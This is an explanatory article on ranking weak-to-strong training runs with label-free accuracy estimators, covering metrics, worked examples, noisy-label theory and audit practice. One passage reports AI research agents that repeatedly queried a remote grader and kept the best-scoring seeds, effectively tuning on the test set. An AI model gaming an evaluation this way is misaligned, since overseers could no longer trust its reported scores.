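# Ranking weak-to-strong training runs with accuracy estimates made without labels

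## What is ranked, and how is a ranking scored?

In weak-to-strong training, a model called the strong student learns a task from labels supplied by a weak supervisor, which is a less capable model or a person. A label is the answer that goes with an item, such as which of two chatbot replies is better or whether a piece of code works. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, but the student often ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from.

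Developers who use weak-to-strong training usually train several models, with different supervisors, methods and settings, and then have to choose among them. If they have true labels for a test set, they can measure each model's accuracy and keep the best. Without true labels, they can use a label-free estimator, a score that needs only the models' outputs or internal states. These scores are often far from the true accuracy, but choosing a model depends only on how the models rank, so even very inaccurate scores may be good enough if they put the models in the right order.

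### The weak-to-strong setup

The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which studies how people might supervise models whose work they cannot check, such as a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. The experiment uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor and has three steps.

1. They trained a small model on true labels to create the weak supervisor. Its predictions on examples outside its own training data became the weak labels.
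2. They trained a large model, the strong student, on those weak labels.
3. They trained the same large model on true labels instead. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling, an indication of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

The student's accuracy usually falls between the supervisor's and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues express its position as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

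PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test items, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. On 22 language-classification datasets, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level supervisor taught GPT-4. They usually recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

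When the supervisor and the ceiling are fixed, PGR increases with the student's accuracy, so ranking runs by either gives the same order. When supervisors differ, the two orders can differ. If a second supervisor with 70% accuracy produces a student with 74%, under the same ceiling of 80%, the PGR is only 0.4. But the second student is more accurate than the first, and a developer who wants the best model should choose it. The quantity to be ranked is therefore the student's true accuracy.

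Both the ceiling and PGR require true labels, which are unavailable in the real situation because people who cannot judge the answers cannot build an answer key for tuning either. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this but used true labels "for scientific and evaluation purposes", checking their methods against them many times during development. To guard against overfitting to the test data, they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets, leaving out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. This tuning still required true labels for the eight datasets.

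A more recent experiment shows how much such access can help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, describes AI agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. The agents never had the true labels in their workspace, but they could send predictions to a remote grader as often as they liked and get back the PGR. Wen and colleagues observe that this effectively made the test set a validation set, meaning data used for tuning. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that the grader scored highest, and used it to train the next generation. A developer without the true labels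 has no such grader and would need some other score for the agents to use in identifying the best run.

In 2023, it was an open question whether any label-free score could replace the grader. Burns and colleagues listed estimating errors "at test time without any labels" among the problems for future work.

### What a configuration includes

A configuration is one complete set of training choices, and each finished configuration yields one candidate. It has five parts:

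- the weak supervisor, which may be a single model, a person, a set of hand-written rules or a weighted mixture of several sources;
- the training method, for example plain training on the weak labels, or training with an added term that rewards the student for confident answers even where they contradict the supervisor;
- the hyperparameters, numerical settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data;
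- the seed, which fixes random elements such as the order in which the student sees the examples;
- the stopping point, meaning which of the saved states of the model, or checkpoints, the developer keeps.

Three supervisors, four methods, five hyperparameter settings and three seeds make 180 training runs, and ten checkpoints from each run make 1,800 candidates. The candidate pool is the set the developer chooses from. Its make-up matters because 1,800 candidates from one sweep may include hundreds that differ only by a seed or a few training steps, while a pool of three supervisors may contain accuracy differences of ten points.

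Some choices of this kind are already made with a label-free score. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels, which amounts to ranking checkpoints by their agreement with the supervisor. Using true labels would often have given a better stopping point.

### The families of label-free estimator

Most of the scores in use belong to one of six families.

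- Weak-label agreement is the share of items on which the student gives the same answer as its weak supervisor. It costs almost nothing to compute, but a student with 100% agreement has merely copied the supervisor, errors included, and has a PGR of 0.
- Agreement with other models compares a candidate's answers with those of the rest of the pool. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaF*, start from a majority vote on each item and then estimate jointly how difficult each item is and how reliable each model is.
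- Confidence scores use the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers, most simply the average probability of its top answer. A thresholded version counts the share of items above a cut-off, which the developer sets on other, labelled data so that the share there equals the model's accuracy.
- Dispersion describes how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the classes. The usual measure is the entropy of the model's average prediction, which is zero if everything lands in one class and highest if all classes are equally common.
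- Consistency scores record whether an answer survives a change that should make no difference, such as a reworded question or two replies in reversed order. One method in the study by Wen and colleagues computes 1 − |p − (1 − q)|, where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to the first-placed reply in the two orders.
- Representation measures are based on a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite earlier work in which label-free measures predict weak-to-strong trends, though only under particular assumptions about the representations.

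Confidence and dispersion are separate families of measures because two models can have the same confidence but different dispersion. In a yes/no task where half the true answers are yes, one model might answer yes to every item, while another answers yes to half the items and no to the rest. If both give each answer a probability of 0.95, their average confidence is identical. The first model's average prediction is 95% yes, with an entropy of about 0.29 bits, while the second model's is an even split, with the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The first model is certain to score 50%, a failure that can be detected from its dispersion but not its confidence. The second model may also be wrong about which items are yes, despite its higher dispersion. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore also test hybrids of the two. The most reliable is the nuclear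 norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which is large when predictions are both confident and varied.

Only some of these scores estimate accuracy directly. Average confidence can be read as a percentage of correct answers, and thresholded confidence is designed to be read that way. An entropy of 0.9 bits does not correspond to any accuracy without a conversion fitted on labelled data, but entropy can still rank models, and that ranking can be checked the same way as any other.

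### Measures of error and of order

To check a ranking, researchers keep a set of true labels hidden from both the training and the estimator. They compute the label-free scores first and use the held-back labels only afterwards, to find the true accuracies. Write n for the number of candidates, aᵢ for the true accuracy of candidate i and eᵢ for its estimate. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two:

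mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |eᵢ − aᵢ|

The remaining measures disregard that distance. Spearman's ρ compares positions. If dᵢ is the difference between a candidate's place in the estimated order and its place in the true order, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ compares pairs. Among n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that the estimator puts in the right order and D the number that it reverses:

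τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both run from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Every reversed pair lowers τ by the same amount. ρ squares each candidate's displacement, so a single candidate far out of place lowers it more than several small slips do.

Pairwise accuracy is C divided by the number of pairs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show that when there are no ties, τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1, so the two measures carry the same information. They prefer pairwise accuracy because it is easier to interpret. An accuracy of 80%, for example, means that four in five pairs are in the right order. They use it outside weak-to-strong training, to test whether the order of small language models, each trained on a different body of text, predicts the order of larger models trained on the same texts.

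Ties occur, for instance when two neighbouring checkpoints get the same number of test items right, and the formulas above then need adjusting. Hu and colleagues use a version of τ whose denominator accounts for ties in either list, and they compute ρ as the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Selection regret concerns the final choice alone:

selection regret = accuracy of the best candidate − accuracy of the candidate with the highest estimate

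The score is in accuracy points, so it directly measures the accuracy lost by not having labels. Li and Cai apply the same idea to weighting several weak supervisors, but use the student's squared error instead of accuracy.

### Five runs and two estimators

Suppose a developer has five training runs, and two label-free estimators produce the following percentages.

| Run | True accuracy | Estimator A | Estimator B |
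|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | 72 | 91 | 74 |
| 3 | 74 | 93 | 73 |
| 4 | 75 | 92 | 72 |
| 5 | 78 | 96 | 76 |

Estimator A's estimates are 17 to 19 points too high for every run, but its ranking swaps only runs 3 and 4. Each of those runs is one place off, so Σ dᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Estimator B is never more than four points off, but it reverses the order of the first four runs. Runs 1 and 4 are each off by three places and runs 2 and 3 by one, so Σ dᵢ² = 20 and ρ = 0. Only four of the ten pairs, those that include run 5, are in the right order, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

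| Measure | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 18.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Selection regret | 0 points | 0 points |

Which estimator is better depends on the decision. If the developer may release a model only when its accuracy exceeds 80%, Estimator B leads to the right decision for all five runs and Estimator A leads to the wrong one for all five. If the developer wants to drop the two worst runs and continue training the others, using Estimator A correctly eliminates runs 1 and 2, while using Estimator B eliminates runs 3 and 4, two of the three best. If the developer wants only to keep one model, the estimators are equally good, since both score run 5 highest.

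That last result depends on run 5. If run 5 had crashed, Estimator A would have picked run 3, with a regret of one point. Estimator B would have picked run 1, the worst of the remaining four, with a regret of four points, and its ρ and τ would both have been −1. A regret of zero in one pool can therefore come from a single candidate so much better than the rest that almost any score ranks it first. A random pick has an average regret of four points in the full pool and two points in the pool of four, so Estimator B does worse than a random pick in the smaller pool.

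In real rankings too, a higher ρ does not guarantee the right first choice. Hu and colleagues tested their agreement-based method on ordinary classifiers, outside weak-to-strong training. For 20 models that sort Java programs by the problem they solve, the ranking had a ρ of 0.96 and identified the ten best models exactly, but put the wrong model first. For 20 models that rate Amazon reviews, ρwas lower, at 0.80, but the first choice was right. Hu and colleagues measured the first choice by overlap, which shows whether the choice was right but not how much accuracy a wrong choice loses. Regret measures that loss. Other measures fall between ρ and these first-choice measures, such as the weighted form of Kendall's τ that Deng and colleagues report, which is designed for settings where finding the best candidate matters most.

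Low absolute error and accurate ranking often go together. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predict language models' scores on a full test from their scores on a small part of it, and their best methods generally improve both error and ranking. However, those predictors use true scores and learn from models whose full scores are known, which ties their estimates to the real scale in a way that label-free scores are not. Even so, the paper reports the two kinds of measure separately.

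### Several models or several datasets

Much of the research on label-free estimation is about predicting which of many unlabeled datasets a fixed model does well on. For example, a company might want to know whether its image classifier will be more accurate on foggy images than on snowy ones. Choosing a weak-to-strong run instead requires comparing many models on one dataset.

A score that tracks one model's accuracy across many datasets may not rank many models well on one dataset. Deng and colleagues tested the same 12 scores on both tasks, using image classifiers. For one model on many datasets, they measured how closely a straight line fitted the relation between score and accuracy (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). The entropy measure of dispersion averaged 0.914, fifth best of the 12. For many models on one dataset, they measured Spearman's ρ between score and accuracy, and the same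 measure averaged 0.529, which placed it eleventh. The two averages can't be compared directly because R² and ρ are different quantities, but the drop in rank is informative. On two of the datasets ρ was clearly negative, meaning that models with more evenly spread predictions tended to be less accurate.

One likely reason is that a model that is overconfident on one dataset tends to be overconfident on all of them, so changes in its score mostly reflect the data. But different models are overconfident to different degrees, so one may score higher because it is more accurate or just because it is more confident.

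## How can an estimate be wrong about accuracy but right about order?

A label-free estimator puts two models in the right order if its errors on the two are similar enough. As before, aᵢ is the true accuracy of candidate i. Write bᵢ for its estimation error, the estimate minus the true accuracy. If candidate 1 is the more accurate of a pair, it gets the higher estimate exactly when

a₁ − a₂ > b₂ − b₁

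An error common to all candidates does not change their order, because b₂ − b₁ is then zero. In the five-run example above, Estimator A was 19 points too high for run 3 and 17 points too high for run 4. These errors differ by two points, more than the true gap of one point, so the two runs swapped places. Estimator B was four points too high for run 1 and three points too low for run 4. Both errors are small, but they differ by seven points and the true gap was four, so these runs also swapped places.

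The errors don't have to be equal either. An estimator that halves every gap has a different error for each candidate, but the order stays the same because the estimate still rises with accuracy.

Ranking mistakes should therefore be most common among closely matched candidates. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) gives an example from outside weak-to-strong training. It compares 11 document-search systems on four datasets, which makes 220 pairs, using relevance labels written by a language model. On one common measure of search quality, the model's labels gave a different order from the reference labels for 27 pairs. In 20 of those, the difference between the two systems was within the measurement noise of the reference labels.

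For the same reason, estimates can follow the true scores well overall and still rank some models wrongly. In *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, Jung and Lease (2012) estimated the performance of ten classifiers from the classifiers' own outputs. The estimates correlated strongly with the true scores for three of four performance measures. Adding labels from crowd workers significantly improved the rank correlation but not the correlation between scores. One possible reason is that a few very good or very bad classifiers can produce a high correlation between scores even when the order of the others is wrong.

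### Agreement when the errors are independent

For weak-label agreement, the estimation error has an exact formula. Suppose a task has two classes and the weak supervisor is wrong on a share e of the items. Suppose also that the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's, so the student is equally accurate on the items that the supervisor gets right and the items it gets wrong. With two classes, the student and the supervisor agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

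agreement = (1 − e) × accuracy + e × (1 − accuracy) = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy

If e is 0.3, a student with 80% accuracy has 62% agreement, and a student with 76% accuracy has 60.4%. As estimates of accuracy, these figures are 18 and 15.6 points too low, but the order is right. The gap between the two students shrinks from 4 points to 1.6.

Ranking students by agreement gives the correct order as long as e is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every student has 50% agreement, and above 0.5, more accurate students have lower agreement.

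Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for c classes when every wrong label is equally likely. In terms of accuracy, it is

agreement = e/(c − 1) + (1 − ce/(c − 1)) × accuracy

With ten classes and 30% of the labels wrong (e = 0.3), a 4-point gap shrinks to about 2.7 points, and the order stays the same until 90% of the labels are wrong. To check the formula, Toner and Storkey trained a network on images of handwritten digits after randomly changing 36% of the labels. They measured its accuracy on clean and noisy labels after every pass through the data, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

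Smaller gaps are harder to detect with a limited number of test items. With two classes and e = 0.3, the accuracy gap between two students is 2.5 times smaller when measured with weak labels than with true labels. The number of labels needed grows with the square of that factor, so a developer needs about six times as many weak labels to separate the students equally reliably. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated a similar ratio for measuring a single classifier's performance. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) compared a score based on unlabeled data with accuracy on noisy labels and found that the score's advantage in Kendall's τ was largest when the noise was high and the test set small.

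### When students copy the supervisor's errors

The student's and supervisor's errors are unlikely to be independent in weak-to-strong training, because the student learns from the supervisor's errors along with its correct answers. If the errors were independent, agreement between student and supervisor could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy, even for a perfect student. Burns and colleagues found that after plain training on weak labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so their students must have copied some of the errors.

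To allow for copying, let p be the supervisor's accuracy, u the student's accuracy on the items where the supervisor is right, and v its accuracy on the items where the supervisor is wrong. With two classes, a student that is right where the supervisor is wrong disagrees with it, so

accuracy = pu + (1 − p)v

agreement = pu + (1 − p)(1 − v)

Consider two students of a supervisor with 70% accuracy. Student A has u = 0.95 and v = 0.40, and student B has u = 0.97 and v = 0.20. On 1,000 test items, they get these results:

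| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the supervisor is right (700 items) | 665 | 679 |
| Correct where the supervisor is wrong (300 items) | 120 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 73.9% |
| Agreement | 84.5% | 91.9% |

Student A is 4.6 points more accurate than student B, but its agreement with the supervisor is 7.4 points lower. It corrects 60 more of the supervisor's errors, and each correction raises accuracy and lowers agreement.

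The general condition comes from comparing the two differences. Write Δu and Δv for the differences between the students in u and v:

difference in accuracy = pΔu + (1 − p)Δv

difference in agreement = pΔu − (1 − p)Δv

These have the same sign exactly when |pΔu| > |(1 − p)Δv|. For students A and B, the left side is 1.4 points and the right side is 6 points, so agreement reverses their order. Agreement ranks two students correctly only when they differ more in how many of the supervisor's right answers they keep than in how many of its errors they correct.

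Agreement minus accuracy gives the estimation error, (1 − p)(1 − 2v), in which only v varies between students. If all students correct the same share of errors, agreement is wrong by the same amount for each of them, so it ranks them correctly and gives the right differences in accuracy between them. For example, student C, with u = 0.85 and v = 0.40, has 71.5% accuracy and 77.5% agreement, both exactly 7 points below student A's.

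Good students are especially hard to rank by their agreement with the supervisor. Once a student keeps all of the supervisor's right answers, it can only improve by correcting the supervisor's errors. Its accuracy and agreement add up to 1 + p, where p is the supervisor's accuracy, so ranking such students by agreement reverses their order by accuracy. This is why some theoretical work uses disagreement with the supervisor to measure a student's gain.

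Students in real experiments differ in v. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, a training term that rewards confident answers, lowered agreement mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it also raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In such cases, ranking by agreement would tend to put plain training first, even though plain training produces the less accurate student. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

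*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a simpler example. The supervisor labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that sees only which words occur can learn to look for those two words. It would then agree perfectly with the supervisor but be no more accurate. A student built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text corrects some of the supervisor's errors, so it is more accurate but agrees with the supervisor less often.

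Lang and colleagues attribute a student's corrections of its supervisor's errors to the similarity between items. If a student usually gives similar documents the same label, it cannot copy an error on one document without also mislabeling similar documents that the supervisor labeled correctly. How much this helps depends on the student's representation and training, which can both vary within a candidate pool.

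With more than two classes, a student can disagree with a wrong supervisor and still be wrong. The second term of agreement is then the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies exactly, which is no longer 1 − v. In either case, a developer who sees only the agreement cannot work out u and v, and unlabeled data alone may not be enough to determine the order.

### Which kinds of label noise preserve the order?

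Research on noisy labels, which mostly concerns image classifiers and randomly changed labels, asks when accuracy on wrong labels can still identify the best model. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that it can under three assumptions:

- the probability of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class, a condition known as class-conditional noise;
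- for every class, the correct label is more likely than any other single label;
- the possible models include a perfect classifier.

The perfect classifier then has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels, and any model that approaches this maximum also approaches perfect accuracy on the true labels. But a developer's candidates are usually all imperfect, and the theorem does not guarantee that accuracy on the noisy labels ranks them correctly.

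Some mistakes lower a model's agreement with the labels more than others. Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that an item of class i receives the label j. In Chen and colleagues' proof, each time a model mistakes class i for class j, its expected agreement falls in proportion to Tᵢᵢ − Tᵢⱼ. Mistakes on a class with unreliable labels therefore lower agreement only a little.

Suppose half of a set of programs work and half are broken. A weak supervisor labels 95% of the working programs correctly but only 60% of the broken ones. Model X rejects 10% of the working programs and all of the broken ones, so its accuracy is 95%. Model Y accepts all of the working programs and 40% of the broken ones, so its accuracy is 80%. If the supervisor's errors are otherwise random, X agrees with it on 73.0% of programs and Y on 73.5%. The 15-point gap in accuracy doesn't show up in agreement because the supervisor also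 accepts many broken programs, so Y loses little agreement by accepting them.

A different measure can solve this problem. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) explains that two measures can be optimized without knowing the noise rates. One is balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. The other is AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one. In the example, the developer could calculate agreement separately for programs labeled working and programs labeled broken, then average the two. Model X would score 78.2% and model Y 68.8%, which is the right order.

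In simulations in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022), AUC also preserved the order of 100 scoring functions, whereas two common training losses did not. However, this depends on the noise being class-conditional. When the error rate varies among items of the same class, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the classifier with the lowest possible balanced error on the noisy labels can differ from the one with the lowest on the true labels.

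Toner and Storkey proved that noisy accuracy selects the best model from every pool, on every dataset, only if all items have the same error rate, all wrong labels are equally likely, and the correct label remains the most likely one. If the error rate varies between items, the result also depends on which items each model gets right. A model that does well on items with unreliable labels agrees with the labels less often than one that does well on items with reliable labels. For a supervisor that is always right on some items and always wrong on others, the same algebra gives the condition on u and v above.

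Noisy labels often work better in practice than these results suggest, at least for choosing when to stop training. Chen and colleagues compared noisy and clean labels for this purpose on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with real labeling errors. With plain training, the checkpoint selected with noisy labels had a test accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 69.0% for the one selected with clean labels. Toner and Storkey made the same comparison using six training losses on ten image datasets with artificial noise. Noisy labels matched or beat clean ones in 93% of these settings, including many where the theory offers no strong guarantee.

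The 93% figure comes from a lenient test, which counts any overlap between the uncertainty ranges of three runs as a match. In one setting, stopping with noisy labels gave an average accuracy of 53.9% and stopping with clean labels gave 75.1%, but the noisy results varied so much that the ranges overlapped. The type of model also matters. When Toner and Storkey used noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree, a classifier that applies a sequence of simple tests, the tree they chose was 18 points less accurate than the best one. A neural network trained on the same data reached its highest accuracy on noisy labels and on clean labels at almost the same time.

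Another reason to be careful about applying these results to weak-to-strong training is that they require the correct label to be the most likely one for every item. Toner and Storkey found that noisy and clean stopping diverged as soon as the noise broke this condition. A weak model that always gives the same answer to the same item breaks the condition on every item it gets wrong. Lang and colleagues make the related point that a weaker model's errors are determined by the item, which rules out class-conditional noise.

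Fixed errors can also follow patterns. A student may memorize randomly changed labels in its training data, but this doesn't help it predict the random changes in a separate test set. But if a supervisor always prefers the longer of two replies, the student can learn that preference and apply it to new items. Its errors on the test set then match the supervisor's, which is when agreement is most misleading.

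Item-dependent errors have reversed the order of real classifiers. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes two image classifiers trained and evaluated with 40% label noise of this kind. One scored 45.9% on the noisy labels, but its true accuracy was 69.9%. The other scored higher on the noisy labels but was less accurate, so a developer using those labels would have deployed the worse model.

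### Overconfidence that is shared and overconfidence that varies

The pairwise condition also applies to confidence scores. When average confidence is used to estimate accuracy, the error is the model's overconfidence, which is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If two runs have accuracies of 80% and 76% and both are overconfident by 15 points, their scores are 95% and 91%. Both estimates are far too high, but they rank the runs correctly and preserve the 4-point gap between them.

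Overconfidence can vary with training length because a model can keep reducing its training loss without changing any answers. The usual loss for an item is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the training label. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.010, but the answer stays the same. Longer training can therefore raise confidence after accuracy has stopped improving.

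Suppose a short run has 78% accuracy and is overconfident by 6 points, while a long run has 75% accuracy and is overconfident by 18. Their average confidences are 84% and 93%, so ranking by confidence puts the worse run first, because the runs differ by 12 points in overconfidence and only 3 in accuracy. This is a realistic risk in weak-to-strong training, since Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data.

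If longer training improves accuracy, the same bias makes the ranking look better than it is. A long run with 80% accuracy and 15 points of overconfidence scores 95%, while a short run with 76% accuracy and 5 points of overconfidence scores 81%. The order is right, but 10 of the 14 points between the scores come from overconfidence. A developer who tested average confidence only on such runs could wrongly conclude that it would also detect when further training lowers accuracy.

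Training methods can differ in the same way. The confidence loss raises confidence by design, whether or not the answers improve. It helped on most of Burns and colleagues' language datasets, but it sometimes lowered accuracy when the student was not much stronger than its supervisor. Ranking by average confidence would probably place runs with this loss higher in both cases. Ranking by agreement with the supervisor has the opposite bias, because students trained with this loss copy fewer of the supervisor's errors.

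## How is a label-free ranking audited when the runs differ by only a few points?

A developer who has only unlabeled data cannot tell whether copied errors or uneven overconfidence have put the runs in the wrong order. On tasks where true labels exist, researchers can hold them back and audit the ranking against them. The result depends on many small choices and, when the runs are only a few points apart, heavily on chance.

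### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the candidate pool. The auditor lists the runs and checkpoints to be ranked and decides in advance what to do with runs that crash or give the same answer to every item.
2. Fix the estimator and all its settings, including whether a higher score should mean higher accuracy.
3. Compute a score for every candidate from its outputs on unlabeled test items, and save the scores.
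4. Reveal the held-back labels and measure each candidate's accuracy.
5. Report ρ, τ and selection regret, along with the regret of simple rules for choosing a run.

A score's direction matters because some scores can correlate either positively or negatively with accuracy, as dispersion did in the tests by Deng and colleagues. An auditor who picks the direction after seeing the labels can turn a ρ of −0.9 into 0.9.

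Small pools make lucky results common. With five runs, 5 of the 120 possible orders have a ρ of at least 0.9, so a random score reaches 0.9 about 4% of the time, or 8% if the auditor can also choose its direction. If the auditor tries six unrelated random scores, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is over 20%, even if the auditor can't choose their directions.

An audit should report regret because rank measures can favor the wrong estimator. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studied this outside weak-to-strong training. It compared six methods for choosing among 43 image-and-text models on 22 tasks, using a text description of each task and the models' accuracy on other tasks. For each pair of methods on each task, the paper checked whether the method with the better rank score had also picked the more accurate model. Kendall's τ among the top five models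 favored the method with the worse pick in 43.1% of comparisons, with an average loss of 2.5 accuracy points. That version of τ covers only models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, so τ over a whole pool may be a better guide.

### One task at a time

An auditor with several tasks can compute ρ within each task and average the results, or pool all the candidates and compute a single ρ. Pooling can make a useless estimator look good. Suppose a developer trains three runs on each of three tasks:

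| Task | True accuracy of runs A, B, C | Estimates for runs A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90, 91, 92 | 96, 95, 94 |
| Grammar | 75, 76, 77 | 86, 85, 84 |
| Chat preferences | 60, 61, 62 | 76, 75, 74 |

Within each task, the estimator reverses the order, so ρ is −1 and the chosen run is the worst of the three. Over all nine candidates, Σ dᵢ² is 24 and ρ is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. The high value comes from the 27 pairs that compare runs on different tasks. The estimator correctly ranks sentiment as easier than grammar, but the developer never has to choose between a sentiment run and a grammar run.

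Pooling can also make a good estimator look bad. A score that is 20 points too high on one task and accurate on another may order the runs perfectly within each task and still have a low pooled ρ. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026), an audit of scores for choosing models that detect unusual sounds, avoids both problems by computing ρ, pairwise accuracy and regret for each selection task before averaging.

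### Seeds and ties

Four training methods with five seeds each give 20 candidates and 190 pairs, but 40 of those pairs differ only by seed. If the developer wants to deploy one of the 20 models, the audit should include those 40 pairs. If the developer wants to pick a method for future training, the auditor should average each method's accuracies and scores over its seeds, which leaves four candidates and six pairs. The two audits can disagree, because a score may separate good seeds from bad ones without showing which method is better.

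A single run is weak evidence about a method, even with true labels. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they tried 30 hyperparameter settings on each of eight model architectures and repeated the whole experiment 30 times with new data splits. In each repeat, they ranked the architectures using the settings with the best validation accuracy.

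On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, two repeats ordered 7.2 of the 28 pairs differently on average, so the order in one repeat predicted the order in another with a pairwise accuracy of only 74%, or a τ of about 0.49. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, where the architectures were further apart relative to the noise, only 2.5 pairs changed order. A label-free estimator with a τ of 0.5 on MRPC would predict the order in a new repeat about as well as true labels from an earlier one, even though that τ would look mediocre.

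Ties need a rule too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use a common version of Kendall's τ called τ-b:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D + U))

τ-b is (C − D)/√((C + D + T)(C + D + U)), where C and D are again the numbers of correctly ordered and reversed pairs, T is the number of pairs tied only in the estimate, and U is the number tied only in the true scores. Suppose an estimator orders six of ten pairs correctly, reverses one and ties the other three. Its τ-b is 5/√(10 × 7) = 0.60. If the auditor broke the ties at random, the average τ would be 0.50, so τ-b gives some credit for ties, which do not help the developer choose.

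When several candidates tie for first place, the audit of sound-detection models calculates regret from their average performance, which is the expected result of picking one at random. If an estimator gives every candidate the same score, ρ is undefined. The sound audit sets ρ to zero in that case, while *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) leaves it undefined. For an estimator with a ρ of 0.6 on six tasks and constant scores on four others, the average ρ is 0.6 if those four are left out and 0.36 if they count as zeros.

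An auditor can also count true accuracies as tied when they are too close to separate. Jung and Lease ranked their ten classifiers only by differences that were statistically significant on 1,000 expert labels, so five classifiers with accuracies between 68% and 70% shared first place. This avoids penalizing an estimator for missing differences that are too small to establish with the true labels.

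### Tuned settings and simple baselines

Many estimators have settings, such as a confidence cut-off or the layer that supplies the activations. If the auditor chooses these settings to maximize ρ on the held-back labels, the ranking is no longer label-free. This concern applies to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which tuned the settings of its representation measure for each dataset. A developer with a new unlabeled task could not repeat that tuning.

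Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of such leaks on two earlier selection methods. Both methods chose their input features using all tasks, including the one under test, and both used each model's accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet as an input, even when ImageNet was the task under test. Removing both leaks lowered the methods' rank scores by 14.3% on average. For one method, τ among the top five fell from 0.27 to 0.18. The remedy is to choose settings on other tasks and leave the audited task out completely.

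Comparisons between estimators are unfair if only one has been tuned on the held-back labels. Fregonara and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers. When they tuned one architecture on the test set and its rivals on a validation set, 18 of 40 architectures moved up in the ranking. When they tuned all of them on the test set, accuracies rose but the order hardly changed. The second result might not hold for estimators, since an estimator with ten adjustable settings can gain more from tuning than one with none.

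The auditor should also compare the estimator with rules that need no score. Picking a run at random has an average regret equal to the pool's best accuracy minus its mean accuracy. Other simple rules are to keep the last checkpoint or use the method that worked best on earlier labeled tasks.

Simple rules can be hard to beat. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, the two earlier methods had average regrets of 7.1 and 7.4 points. Always choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on the other tasks gave a regret of 5.8 points, and giving more weight to similar tasks reduced it to 4.7. An audit that compared the earlier methods only with a random pick would not have shown that a simple average did better.

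### Confidence intervals and comparisons between estimators

The ρ from one audit is an estimate that would change with other test items or other runs. Auditors usually measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They resample the original data with replacement, recompute ρ, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval.

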